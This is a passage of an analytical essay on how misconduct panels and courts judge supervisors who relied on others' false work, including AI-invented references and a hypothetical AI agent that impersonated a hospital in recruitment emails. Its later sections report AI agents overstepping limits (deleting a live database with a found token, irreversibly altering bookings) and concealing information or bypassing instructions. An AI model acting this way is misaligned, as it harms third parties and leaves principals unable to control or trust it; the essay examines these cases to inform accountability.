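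The student accused his adviser of having known all along. The university found no evidence of this and dropped the case against the adviser at the inquiry stage, and the NSF Office of Inspector General agreed with that decision in its *Closeout Memorandum*. Neither faulted him for relying on the student to check the student's own work. Under ORI's definition, he plainly knew of a risk, because the student had already confessed once, but he did not show indifference to it. The word "indifference", which HHS added to the 2024 rule, would therefore protect an adviser like this one.

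In the three files that go into detail, the supervisors mostly had not looked at the original records. The two in the first case never checked the notebooks, and the mentor did not require his laboratory to keep any. Even the careful adviser had not seen the original printouts behind one of the papers. The supervisors differed much more in how they reacted to doubt. The adviser had suspect results repeated and held one back, while the mentor went on using his suspect results for years. The supervisors in the first case fall between these two, and the Inspector General and NSF disagreed about them. Repeated failures to reproduce the mentor's results persuaded NSF, but one expert's reservations in the first case did not.

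### Six references that did not exist

Two recent Norwegian cases concern writing instead of laboratory work, which is closer to what many people now delegate to AI. In February 2025 a college reported doubts about the references in an article by a doctoral candidate and the candidate's main supervisor, who worked at another institution. Librarians there found five references to works that did not exist, and a sixth in another of the pair's articles. The pair blamed repeated revisions, translation and a language-editing firm. The firm replied that it was careful about changing references and always delivered its edits as tracked changes.

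The faculty considered the breach a less serious one. The institution's integrity committee disagreed, found both authors guilty of misconduct and wanted one article retracted. Both appealed to the National Commission (Granskingsutvalget), which reversed both findings in March 2026. Its statements on the supervisor (case 2026/6) and the candidate (case 2026/7) are both titled *Uttalelse i klagesak om mulig vitenskapelig uredelighet i forbindelse med fiktive referanser*.

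The authors won because the breach was not serious enough. The Commission regards inventing data or information as the core of fabrication, and invented references in an introduction as a marginal case. Such references would clearly count as fabrication if the claims in the text had no basis in real literature or gave a distorted picture of it. The authors could name the real works they had meant for four of the six references, and their corrections changed only one word of the text. The Commission called this a breach of good citation practice, closer to sloppiness than to invention. It therefore did not have to decide whether anyone had been grossly negligent. It commented on the authors' care anyway, and those comments are useful guidance, though the outcome did not depend on them.

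The original complaint suggested that AI had produced the references, the candidate denied it, and the local committee thought it clearly more likely than not. The Commission found no explanation sufficiently proved, but it still judged the candidate negligent. In its view, authors must check their work before publication in a way that catches such errors, however they arose, and the candidate should have had an adequate system for keeping track of references. The Commission did not accept being a trainee with a part-time job elsewhere as an excuse, since students learn to cite properly well before they start a doctorate.

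A supervisor has to engage with a candidate's text and sources, but the Commission did not think this duty extended to finding every possible error in references that looked right. In this case, the supervisor was also a co-author. Under the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, known in Norway as the Vancouver recommendations, each author agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work. The Commission therefore treats authors as jointly responsible for the whole work by default, and those who want to divide responsibility differently should make an agreement they can document. The supervisor and candidate had nothing in writing, although both said that the candidate had been responsible for the passages in question.

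The Commission held that someone who is both supervisor and co-author must take more care than either role alone would require, and that an experienced researcher writing with a doctoral candidate should be more alert to this kind of irregularity. The supervisor also had several chances to notice, since one article contained five false references. But the references named real researchers in the field and looked plausible, which counted somewhat in the supervisor's favour. The Commission found "en viss grad av uaktsomhet" (a certain degree of negligence).

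The supervisor argued that nobody in academia checks a co-author's references, and reported that the institution's own pro-rector for research had admitted to never doing it. The Commission answered that, given the Vancouver recommendations, it could not conclude that academics in general have no tradition of checking. The recommendations are unconvincing evidence of what academics do, because they establish only what authors have agreed to answer for, and many people neglect duties they have accepted. The Commission gave a better answer in its advice to the institution, where it said that local practice seemed to have departed from the prevailing norms and that staff needed training. On that view, widespread neglect does not lower the standard. The supervisor's argument might do better in the United States, where misconduct has to depart significantly from accepted practice.

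In an earlier case, 2024/31, the Commission had found a supervisor and co-author grossly negligent for failing to discover plagiarism. It expected less of the supervisor in the later case because invented references of this kind were a less serious breach than the plagiarism. This reasoning is odd if taken literally, since nobody knows before checking whether a text contains plagiarism or a few bad references. It makes more sense as a rule that supervisors should check hardest where an undetected fault would do most damage. That rule would work just as well for the principal of an AI agent.

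The reasoning about the corrections is harder to defend. The Commission took the supervisor's leading role in correcting the articles partly as a sign of responsibility, because someone with no responsibility for the errors would not be expected to help correct them. Although the Commission also approved of the supervisor's conduct, a principal who reads the decision might hesitate to step in. If Dr A stops the agent and writes to the 3,000 recipients, a panel should not treat that as an admission that she was at fault on Monday.

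### A test for supervisors and a lesser charge

Caron and colleagues drew the two questions that they suggest to committees from the American rulings. A committee must answer yes to both, on the balance of probabilities, before it finds misconduct:

1. Did the respondent include false, fabricated or plagiarised data without verifying its accuracy?
2. Did the respondent take sufficient steps to protect the integrity of the data and lower the risk that it was false?

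The second question seems to be the wrong way round. As written, it would find a supervisor guilty for missing one false figure despite taking every sensible precaution, but would clear a supervisor who took none. The intended rule must be that the committee should answer no to it, or should ask whether the respondent failed to take such precautions.

To assess how a supervisor oversaw research, Caron and colleagues suggest examining how the supervisor managed data, how often the supervisor looked at people's daily work, and whether clearly labelled source data exist and support the published findings. They also recommend interviewing current and former members of the laboratory, because the records and the supervisor's own account may not show much about how supervision worked in practice. For a principal who delegates to an AI agent, the equivalent evidence would be the agent's settings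 and logs, which may be easier to obtain than the memories of former staff.

Sauer would be guilty under the corrected test even if saboteurs had altered his images. So would the two supervisors whom NSF declined to find guilty, since they verified nothing and their only precautions were weekly reports and trust. The adviser who had his student's results repeated would probably be cleared, although a strict committee might say that a check that relied on the suspect was not "sufficient". The test is therefore closer to the Inspector General's approach than to NSF's.

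The treatment of the supervisors in case A06110054 is also the best argument for the lesser charge that Caron and colleagues propose, a grossly negligent failure to supervise or to verify research. NSF did not think the supervisors had committed misconduct, but it still reprimanded all three researchers and made them ineligible for new awards until they clarified the published record. It relied on a requirement that grant holders publish all their significant findings. That requirement covered what the paper had left out, but it did not distinguish the student, whose notebooks contradicted the paper, from the two supervisors, who had never checked them. A charge of failing to supervise would have described the supervisors' fault more accurately.

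Even that charge might not fit the Norwegian supervisor, since the Commission found only a certain degree of negligence. That finding seems right, because the references looked genuine and barely affected the articles. The charge is more likely to fit Dr A, who gave the agent a mailbox and a large target and did not look at what it was sending. A panel could conclude this without deciding that she resembles someone who lies to patients.

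### Facts that moved the panels

These facts counted against supervisors:

- The supervisor had personally put the false material together or submitted it, as Sauer had.
- Several people had warned the supervisor, or attempts to reproduce the work had failed, and the supervisor went on using it.
- The supervisor knew that anyone could alter the laboratory's data and that its records were poor.
- The flaws were numerous, or visible to anyone who looked.
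- The supervisor was also an author of the work.
- The supervisor resisted correcting the record after the falsehood came to light.

These helped:

- The supervisor had someone else repeat doubtful work and held back a result that failed.
- The delegate had actively deceived the supervisor.
- The false material looked genuine and made little difference to the findings.

These made little or no difference:

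- Somebody else had created the false material.
- Colleagues did not check such things either.
- Officials had approved the supervisor's course without knowing all the facts.
- Nobody could establish whether AI had produced the errors.

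## Rulings on people who passed on false AI output

In 2025 the Danish Board on Research Misconduct (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) ruled on two cases in which generative AI had invented references. In both cases, the references appeared in an introduction and nobody had disclosed the use of AI. The Board cleared the researchers in the first case and found misconduct in the second. By then, courts had been penalising lawyers for similar mistakes for about two years.

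### A grant application and a manuscript

The first decision, of February 2025, covers cases 2024-10 and 2024-11. An outside consultancy was responsible for a grant application that it prepared with 20 partners, and for writing the introduction, which cited eight works that did not exist. The respondents had not contributed to the introduction, and doing so was not their job. They had reviewed the whole application before submission, in line with their internal guidelines.

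The Board still classed the references as fabrication. In its view, researchers can fabricate when planning research as well as when reporting it, so a grant application can contain fabrication. But the Board cleared the respondents because it found neither intention nor gross negligence. It considered the nature and placement of the references, how the partners had organised the work, and what the consultancy had agreed to do.

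Case 2024-07, decided in May 2025, concerned Hans Bonde, a sports historian who had recently retired from the University of Copenhagen. Bonde had submitted a manuscript to a journal, and its introduction contained ten invented passages and references, including a work supposedly by a John Doe. The journal's editor noticed the errors and Bonde withdrew the manuscript, according to University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026). B.T.'s *Anerkendt dansk professor brugte falske kilder* (2026), published after another newspaper obtained the file, reported that the Board unanimously found that he had committed misconduct, its first such finding in a case about AI.

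Bonde admitted a mistake but denied misconduct. He said he had never used AI in research before and had been under great personal strain. The Board replied that it does not normally give weight to stress when judging fault, and found that he had acted with at least gross negligence.

| | Grant application (2024-10 and 2024-11) | Manuscript (2024-07) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented material | Eight references | Ten passages of text with references |
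| Who was responsible for the introduction | An outside consultancy | The respondent |
| Checking | Respondents reviewed the application under internal guidelines | Respondent missed errors he later called obvious |
| Was it fabrication? | Yes | Yes |
| Fault | Neither intention nor gross negligence | At least gross negligence |
| Result | No misconduct | Misconduct |

The numbers are close, and both sets of references were in an introduction, so the division of labour probably explains most of the difference. In both cases the Board remarked that false answers from AI tools must count as a known problem. This is a strong point against someone who has just used such a tool, but a much weaker one against a partner who reads a consultant's text without knowing how the consultant wrote it. In its annual report, the Board mentions no evidence that the cleared researchers knew.

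Their review also helped them, even though it caught none of the eight references. The Board seems to have asked whether they had followed a reasonable procedure, and it did not hold the procedure's failure against them. That is the right approach to negligence, but the same defence will probably get weaker. Once researchers expect consultants to use AI, guidelines that never require anyone to look up a reference may no longer be reasonable.

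The Board found nobody at fault for the eight references. The consultancy was responsible for the text that contained them, but the case was against the researchers.

### Instrument or assistant

In the passage B.T. quotes, the Board wrote that Bonde had "constructed" the fictitious passages and references "by use of AI". On this description, Bonde made the false text and used the AI as a tool, as someone might use image-editing software to make a false figure. The Board did not describe the AI as an assistant whose work he had failed to supervise.

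The choice affects which defences are open to a respondent. Supervisors accused over a student's data can argue that someone else made it, and they have a stronger case if the student actively deceived them. Bonde could not use either argument if he had constructed the text himself. A user who had no way of knowing that an instrument was defective would have a good excuse, but the Board had already called this defect a known problem.

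Treating the AI as an instrument also fits the result of the other case, although the Board did not explain it this way. If the person who runs the tool is the fabricator, then somebody at the consultancy fabricated the eight references, and the respondents only reviewed another person's text.

Whether the AI was an instrument or an assistant probably made no difference for Bonde. A supervisor who submitted a student's introduction without noticing that it cited a work by John Doe would also look grossly negligent. The Board's wording is slightly strained, because people who construct something usually know they are doing it, while a grossly negligent person may not. The judge in Frank Sauer's case reasoned more simply that a researcher who reports data adopts its flaws. That reasoning works for Bonde whichever role the AI had.

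The instrument view is harder to apply to an agent. Bonde used AI to produce text for an introduction and got what he asked for. Dr A asked for 200 participants, and the agent chose to impersonate a hospital without her seeing that choice. To say that she impersonated a hospital by use of AI would attribute the agent's choice to her. A panel could still blame her for giving the agent so much freedom, but it would have to describe that as a fault in how she delegated.

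### Are invented references data?

Bonde's lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, has asked the Board to reopen the case. He relies on a 36-page opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, who wrote it unpaid at Bonde's request. Nielsen considers the decision invalid, and his main argument concerns the word "data".

The bill for the Danish act, printed in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om videnskabelig uredelighed m.v*, defines fabrication as undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data. According to Nielsen, data generally means the material the research is about, such as measurements or, for a historian, historical sources. Literature cited only as background is not data in this sense. On this reading, Bonde invented no data, so there was no fabrication.

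Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen and a former chair of the university's committee on questionable research practice, disagrees. In University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*, he points to the preparatory works of the act, under which "data" should be read broadly to include every undisclosed construction. The Board took the same view. Its predecessor had gone further and equated a merely misleading reference with constructed data in a decision available on Retsinformation. The Western High Court later reversed that decision, so the Board cannot rely on it much.

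The preparatory works support Riis's reading. Nielsen's reading stays close to what most people understand by fabrication, but it would exclude an invented literature review even if the review was the whole justification for a study. Trivial cases can still fail the separate test of whether the fabrication mattered to the research, which limits the harm of a broad definition.

Bonde's better argument concerns that test. The Board held that the invented passages were not wholly peripheral because an introduction influences the design of the research. But the manuscript was an English adaptation of an article Bonde had already published in Danish. If the invented passages were new to the English version, they cannot have influenced the design of research that was already complete. They could still have misled readers about the state of the field, but that is a smaller harm than the one the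 Board described.

Christoffersen also compares the case with the doctoral thesis whose 38 plagiarised passages the Board excused because most were in a background chapter. He thinks plagiarism is, if anything, worse than what Bonde did, but that depends on who is harmed. Plagiarism wrongs the original author, but the copied text may well be true, whereas an invented source gives the reader no evidence for the claim it supposedly supports. In another 2025 case, the Board found misconduct over only nine plagiarised passages because some were in the candidate's analysis. The Board therefore seems to care more about where a fault occurs than about how often, and Bonde can fairly ask why his introduction counted for more than the background chapter in the first thesis.

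### Stress, experience and obvious errors

A doctor and a psychologist had confirmed Bonde's personal circumstances in writing. Christoffersen argues that the Board could not judge how serious Bonde's negligence was without considering his condition, and that it never heard him in person. He does not claim that Bonde was incapable of responsibility.

The Board did, however, count Bonde's long experience as a researcher against him. Considering his experience but not his stress seems uneven. The two can be partly reconciled, because experience affects what someone should know, while a person under strain can usually postpone submitting a paper. But a fixed rule against considering stress would be too harsh, because someone whose illness prevented them from recognising that they were unfit to work would deserve less blame than a colleague who was in a hurry. The Board left room for such cases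 by saying that stress does not count as a starting point.

Bonde's main defence was that the errors could not have done any harm. He told Kristeligt Dagblad, the newspaper that had obtained the file, that they were absurd and that anyone could see they were pure fiction. Riis does not accept this, and the argument is risky because missing an obvious error is worse than missing a subtle one. Christoffersen conceded this when University Post raised it. By contrast, the Norwegian commission, Granskingsutvalget, gave a supervisor some credit in 2026 because the invented references looked genuine.

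Journals don't always catch obvious errors either. A commenter on a Retraction Watch article described a 2025 materials science paper that cited a work by J. Doe and J. Smith, and reported finding over 300 other suspicious articles by searching for that pair of names. Nobody has confirmed the count, but it gives some reason to doubt that a journal would always have caught the name John Doe.

The finding against Bonde still stands. In November 2025, the Board refused his first request to reopen the case because it contained no new information. Christoffersen acknowledges that the second request contains no new facts, only a fuller legal analysis. When University Post reported on the second request in September 2026, the Board's secretariat had received it, but the Board had not yet decided. Christoffersen wants the case to go back to the university as possible questionable research practice.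 If the Board refuses again, Bonde can go to court, where Nielsen expects him to win.

### What lawyers must do about other people's work

Lawyers have more detailed rules about relying on others than researchers do. Most US states base their professional rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), two of which cover supervision. Rule 5.1 covers lawyers' responsibility for other lawyers they manage or supervise, and Rule 5.3 covers their responsibility for nonlawyers, such as paralegals.

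Both rules make lawyers responsible in two ways. Managers and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other person's conduct meets professional standards. A supervisor who makes no such effort breaks the rule even if the assistant's work is perfect. A lawyer is also responsible for the other person's wrong if the lawyer ordered it or knowingly approved it, or was a manager or direct supervisor who learned of it in time to prevent or reduce the damage and did nothing.

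This structure would suit the recruitment case well, because a panel could hold Dr A responsible without treating her as if she had posed as a hospital herself. Her failure to set any limits on Monday would breach the first duty, whatever the agent did next. If she read the complaint on Thursday and left the agent running, she would also become responsible for the impersonation from then on.

In 2012 the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3, to make clear that the rule also covered services outside the firm. The change made it easier to apply the rule to software, as the ABA's ethics committee did in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. The committee advised managers to set clear policies on AI use and to train their staff. It also applied its earlier outsourcing advice to companies that supply AI tools.

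Under Opinion 512, how much AI output a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The committee gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer need not read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries, and the summaries were accurate.

Sensible people come to trust an assistant this way, and it could work for AI agents too, but only if the test resembles the task. An agent that wrote fifty honest emails when it had plenty of time may behave differently when it is short of time and far from its target. The committee's example is also about summaries that stay inside the firm, where a lawyer can still correct them. A document filed in court needs a stricter check because a judge and an opponent will rely on it.

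### The lawyer who signs

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires somebody to sign every such document in US federal courts. The signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer cannot leave this inquiry to a trusted partner or subordinate. A later amendment made law firms responsible as well, but the signer's duty remained personal.

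The best-known early case about AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger who was suing an airline, used ChatGPT for legal research and got six cases that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document that cited the cases, without reading any of them. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz used ChatGPT again to generate extracts from the invented judgments, and LoDuca filed those too.

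Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely credited with one of the invented cases. Because he had raised the matter himself, not at the airline's request, the law of that circuit allowed a Rule 11 penalty only for bad faith. He based that finding mainly on what the lawyers did after the first warning. Schwartz had reason to think that some of the cases were probably not real but avoided finding out, and LoDuca lied to the court about a holiday to get more time. Castel thought the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake in March.

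Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received the answer that it was. If a student had deceived a supervisor with the same assurance, investigators would count that in the supervisor's favour. Castel gave ChatGPT's answer no such weight. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, and even compared them with the junior lawyers and databases that good lawyers rely on, but he expected the lawyer to be the gatekeeper. A source cannot be used to verify itself, whether one thinks of ChatGPT as an instrument or as an assistant.

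Two decisions from 2025 deal more directly with lawyers who signed filings but had not used the AI tool. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal court in Wyoming found that eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. The court fined the lawyer who had drafted the motion with his firm's own AI platform $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. It fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motion without reading it. The judge held all three to the standard of a reasonable lawyer. The smaller fines seem right because the signers had created less of the danger.

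In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama was much harsher. Lawyers defending a former head of the state's prisons had filed two motions with invented citations. One had added the citations with ChatGPT and had not checked them. The other two had not used the tool but had put their names to the motions without checking the citations. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to show her decision to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She thought fines had plainly failed to deter other lawyers.

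She released their firm, which had a policy on AI and had reacted quickly when the problem came to light. She also released other lawyers who had played no part in the false citations. As in the Danish ruling on the grant application, a reasonable precaution protected people even though it failed, but she released no one who had signed the motions. A lawyer who signs takes on the duty to check, whereas the Danish partners had accepted a division of labour that left the introduction to somebody else.

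### Bad faith and recklessness

Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. In that region, a court can use this power only if the lawyer acted in bad faith, and the federal appeals court there has held that simple recklessness alone is not enough. A judge may, however, infer bad faith from conduct so egregious that it could hardly have any other explanation. Manasco found the lawyers' conduct tantamount to bad faith.

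The word "tantamount" matters here because no one showed that the two lawyers who had not used ChatGPT knew the citations were false. They knew of the risk only in general, because their firm had warned its lawyers about AI and courts had been punishing invented citations for two years. Their fault looks more like gross negligence in the Danish sense, but the court had no such category and had to call it either recklessness or something close to bad faith. American misconduct committees have a similar problem with supervisors.

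In the California case *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI was involved. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. Michael Wilner, the retired judge supervising that part of the case, called the conduct tantamount to bad faith and ordered the two firms to pay a total of about $31,000. He did not penalize any individual lawyer.

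The second firm was in much the same position as the Danish partners, since both had received text from someone else and neither knew about the AI. The firm had to pay, but the partners were not penalized. These results are compatible because ordering a firm to compensate its opponent is mainly a matter of liability, while a misconduct finding is a judgement about a person. Wilner's decision not to penalize the individual lawyers suggests that he saw this distinction, although the phrase "bad faith" blurs it.

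### An English court on trainees and clients

England's High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim about housing. The second was a claim for about £89 million against a bank. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. Eighteen of the 45 cases in that research did not exist.

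Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's use of AI. She compared it with a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister, or for information from an internet search. She therefore treated AI as both an assistant and a tool, with the same duty to check in either case.

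The penalties depended much more on what the lawyers knew. The court did not think the solicitor in the bank case had met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, because he had not known the cases were false. The barrister denied using AI. The court thought she had either deliberately included false cases or given an untruthful account of how they got there, and it held that either was enough to start contempt proceedings. It chose not to, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. It referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators.

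Sharp also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts would in future ask what they had done to prevent such errors. This is close to the first duty in the ABA's supervision rules. Sharp's warning and Manasco's release of the Alabama firm together give organisations good reason to write AI policies and make sure people follow them.

### How common the problem is

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked for fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from an open-access archive, published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their system compared each reference with the record its identifier pointed to. If the two did not match, it searched four databases for the reference and classed it as fabricated if none contained it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake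 references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. About 91% of the references the system classed as fabricated really were, so a few hundred of them may be genuine. But the team could verify only 97 million of the 126 million references in these papers, and the rest may include more fabricated ones. The timing of the increase suggests that AI writing tools contributed to it, but Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, and an author who buys a paper from one has not made an honest mistake.

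By February 2026, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted more than 98% of the papers found to have fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). That figure doesn't cover misconduct findings. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and is a matter for institutions. But institutions can judge only the cases that someone reports to them.

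Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, think publishers should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors accept responsibility for the whole paper. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how far the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two false references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes by people who had not checked what an AI tool gave them. In one paper, by contrast, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

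Topaz's "honest mistake" is close to what the Danish Board called gross negligence, since Bonde also used an AI tool and did not verify the output. The number of invented references matters, because a careful author could miss one but would hardly miss ten. But the label depends even more on what authors are expected to know. An author who ought to know that AI tools invent sources, and does not check them, has been at least careless, and "honest" means only that the author did not intend to deceive.

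The role of the reference also matters, which bears on Nielsen's argument about data. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the audit for not separating references that are critical to a paper's science from the rest. He thinks the critical ones effectively function as data. This middle position seems better than Nielsen's or Riis's. A review article consists largely of claims about other people's work, so its references are close to being its evidence. Topaz and colleagues found that the fabrication rate in review articles was 57% higher than in other papers. In an experimental paper, a false reference in the opening paragraph may not support any of the paper's findings.

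Panels have seen so few of these papers that their rulings may not be typical. Cases tend to reach a panel because somebody checked the work, as an editor did in Bonde's case, librarians did in Norway and the opposing lawyers did in *Mata*. Some accusations also fail. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reported that Sweden's national board dismissed a case in September 2026 against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, over alleged hallucinated references in a book. Dignum had disputed the allegation.

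In every case where a panel or court found fault, a person had handled the false text before it reached the people it could mislead. Bonde submitted the manuscript, LoDuca signed the filing, and the English solicitor put his client's research before a judge. Each of them had the whole text and could have checked the references. The judges and the Board could therefore ask a fairly simple question about what the person did when handling it. Nobody could ask that question about Dr A's 3,000 emails, because the agent sent each one without anyone reading it.

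## The principal's own act and the care it required

A supervisor usually gets a last chance to stop a student's false work, because a draft harms nobody until someone submits it. Submission also gives judges a clear act to examine, as it did in Frank Sauer's case. An AI agent may cause harm as soon as it acts, and Dr A never had a document to sign.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal. The user could have checked the booking carefully and found nothing wrong, because the harm fell on someone else.

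A panel has to examine what the principal did before and during the agent's work. A principal can be at fault in choosing the agent, instructing it, giving it permissions, monitoring it, or responding to warnings.

### Five points at which a principal can be at fault

Two official documents help to describe a failure at each point. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

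Choosing an agent means matching it to a task, since even a good agent can be unsuitable for a particular task. IMDA lists factors that raise the risk, including access to outside systems, freedom to plan every step, and actions that are hard to reverse. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation. Dr A's task was risky on all three counts. A principal fails in this choice by handing over such a task without asking whether an agent should do it, or by using a model that did badly in tests when a safer one was available. The evidence would include the test reports the principal had, any written risk assessment, and any earlier trial of the agent on a smaller task.

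The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend instructing agents with clear, constrained objectives and explicit "do-not-do" rules. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. Dr A similarly set a number and a deadline without saying how the agent should meet them. The failure is to demand a result and leave the means open when an obvious shortcut would hurt someone. This is fairly easy to prove if the system has kept the instruction word for word, whereas a conversation with a human assistant may survive only in two people's memories. But the agencies also warn that agents may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives, so a rule against impersonation would have lowered the risk without removing it.

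Permissions are a stronger safeguard because they limit what an agent can do even if it ignores its instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in a test environment when it had trouble with a credential. In an unrelated file, it found a token that opened PocketOS's cloud account, and it used the token to delete the volume holding the live database. This could happen without anyone granting the agent access to that database, because someone had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. A panel should therefore ask what the agent could reach, which may be much more than the principal meant to give it. The settings, the credentials and the dates of any changes to them would show this.

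Dr A could have let her agent write drafts and kept the sending to herself. IMDA lists sending communications, deleting data and making payments as irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. Letting the agent send messages itself was probably her clearest failure, because the precaution was simple and would have let her see the hospital's name before anyone else did.

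A principal can monitor an agent without watching it constantly. IMDA suggests automatic alerts, for example when an agent repeats a tool call too many times. For more serious alerts, it suggests halting the agent until a person has reviewed them. Dr A wanted 200 participants, so an alert at 500 messages would have been reasonable. A principal fails to take care by letting an agent run for days with nobody watching and no alerts set. Login records and alert settings would be good evidence of this. The agent's logs would be too, if the agent could not alter them, which is why the agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to logs.

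Dr A could not respond to the complaint before she read it on Thursday. But she had let an agent write to thousands of strangers on Monday without arranging for anyone to read the replies, and that led to her failure to respond on Tuesday. A panel would want to know when the complaint arrived, when she opened it, when the agent stopped and how many messages it sent in between. If 2,900 of the 3,000 messages had gone out on Monday, the delay did little further damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend reducing an agent's autonomy and access after a failure. A principal who restarts the same agent with the same settings has ignored a strong warning of further harm.

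These safeguards overlap, so a panel should not just count failures. If Dr A had approved every message, her vague instruction would have done no harm. If the agent could have sent only a fixed text she had written, she would have had less need to watch it. The absence of every safeguard counts against her, because it left nothing in her arrangements that would have stopped the hospital emails.

All this assumes that the principal can still stop the agent. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can deal with many mistakes by agents and that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. Dr A's case is one of the easier ones, since as far as we know she could have shut the agent out of the account at any time.

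### How an agent differs from a student

| | Student | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a bad task | Can refuse, object or ask what the supervisor meant | May refuse or ask, depending on its training and settings |
| Taking blame | A panel can reprimand or bar the student | No panel can punish it in any meaningful way |
| Giving evidence | Can testify, and can lie | Can leave a log; its own explanation may be wrong |
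| Speed | Needs about 100 hours for 3,000 emails, at two minutes each | Can send thousands before anyone looks |
| Error rate | Hardly ever measured | Often measured, but under test conditions |

Supervisors rely on a student's ability to refuse more than they may realise. A student whom Dr A told to recruit 200 people by Friday would have known not to pose as a hospital, and would probably have told her on Wednesday that the target could not be met. A principal can recreate some of this protection with default settings that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. These settings help only when the agent recognises that a case is uncertain, so they will not stop one that treats impersonation as an ordinary way to recruit people.

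Speed matters because much of the supervision of students depends on them working slowly. A student assistant who spent two minutes on each email and worked eight hours a day would have sent about 480 by Tuesday evening. A supervisor who asked to see a few of them on Wednesday morning could have prevented most of the harm. The same casual check would be nearly useless with an agent that had finished on Monday afternoon, so the principal has to do more of the supervising before the work starts.

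An agent's log can be better evidence than most students' memories because it can record exactly what the agent sent and when. The log is less useful for showing why the agent acted as it did. The agencies point out that identical prompts can lead to different actions, so a panel cannot reliably find the reason by running the task again.

If anything, measured error rates make the principal more culpable. No supervisor can look up how often a particular student invents data, but Dr A had an error rate for her agent's model and could have planned around it. That rate is an imperfect guide because agents may behave differently under evaluation. What she could learn from it about the risk of deception is a question about her knowledge.

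### Does blame move up to the principal?

A student's guilt does not by itself relieve the supervisor of blame. NSF found misconduct both by the researcher who made up plant compounds and by the mentor who kept citing them. The adviser whose student altered printouts with scissors escaped blame. Both students were guilty, but the two senior researchers had behaved differently.

A student's guilt can still help a supervisor's defence indirectly, because guilty people hide things and a careful supervisor may miss what someone has hidden well. The supervisor's excuse comes from the concealment rather than the guilt, and an agent can conceal things too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they could do. If Dr A had read a daily summary in which the agent described its emails as coming from her project, she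 would have much the same excuse as a supervisor whose student had lied, even though nobody was guilty of lying to her.

Since a panel cannot blame the agent, it may be inclined to assign the agent's share of the blame to the principal. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

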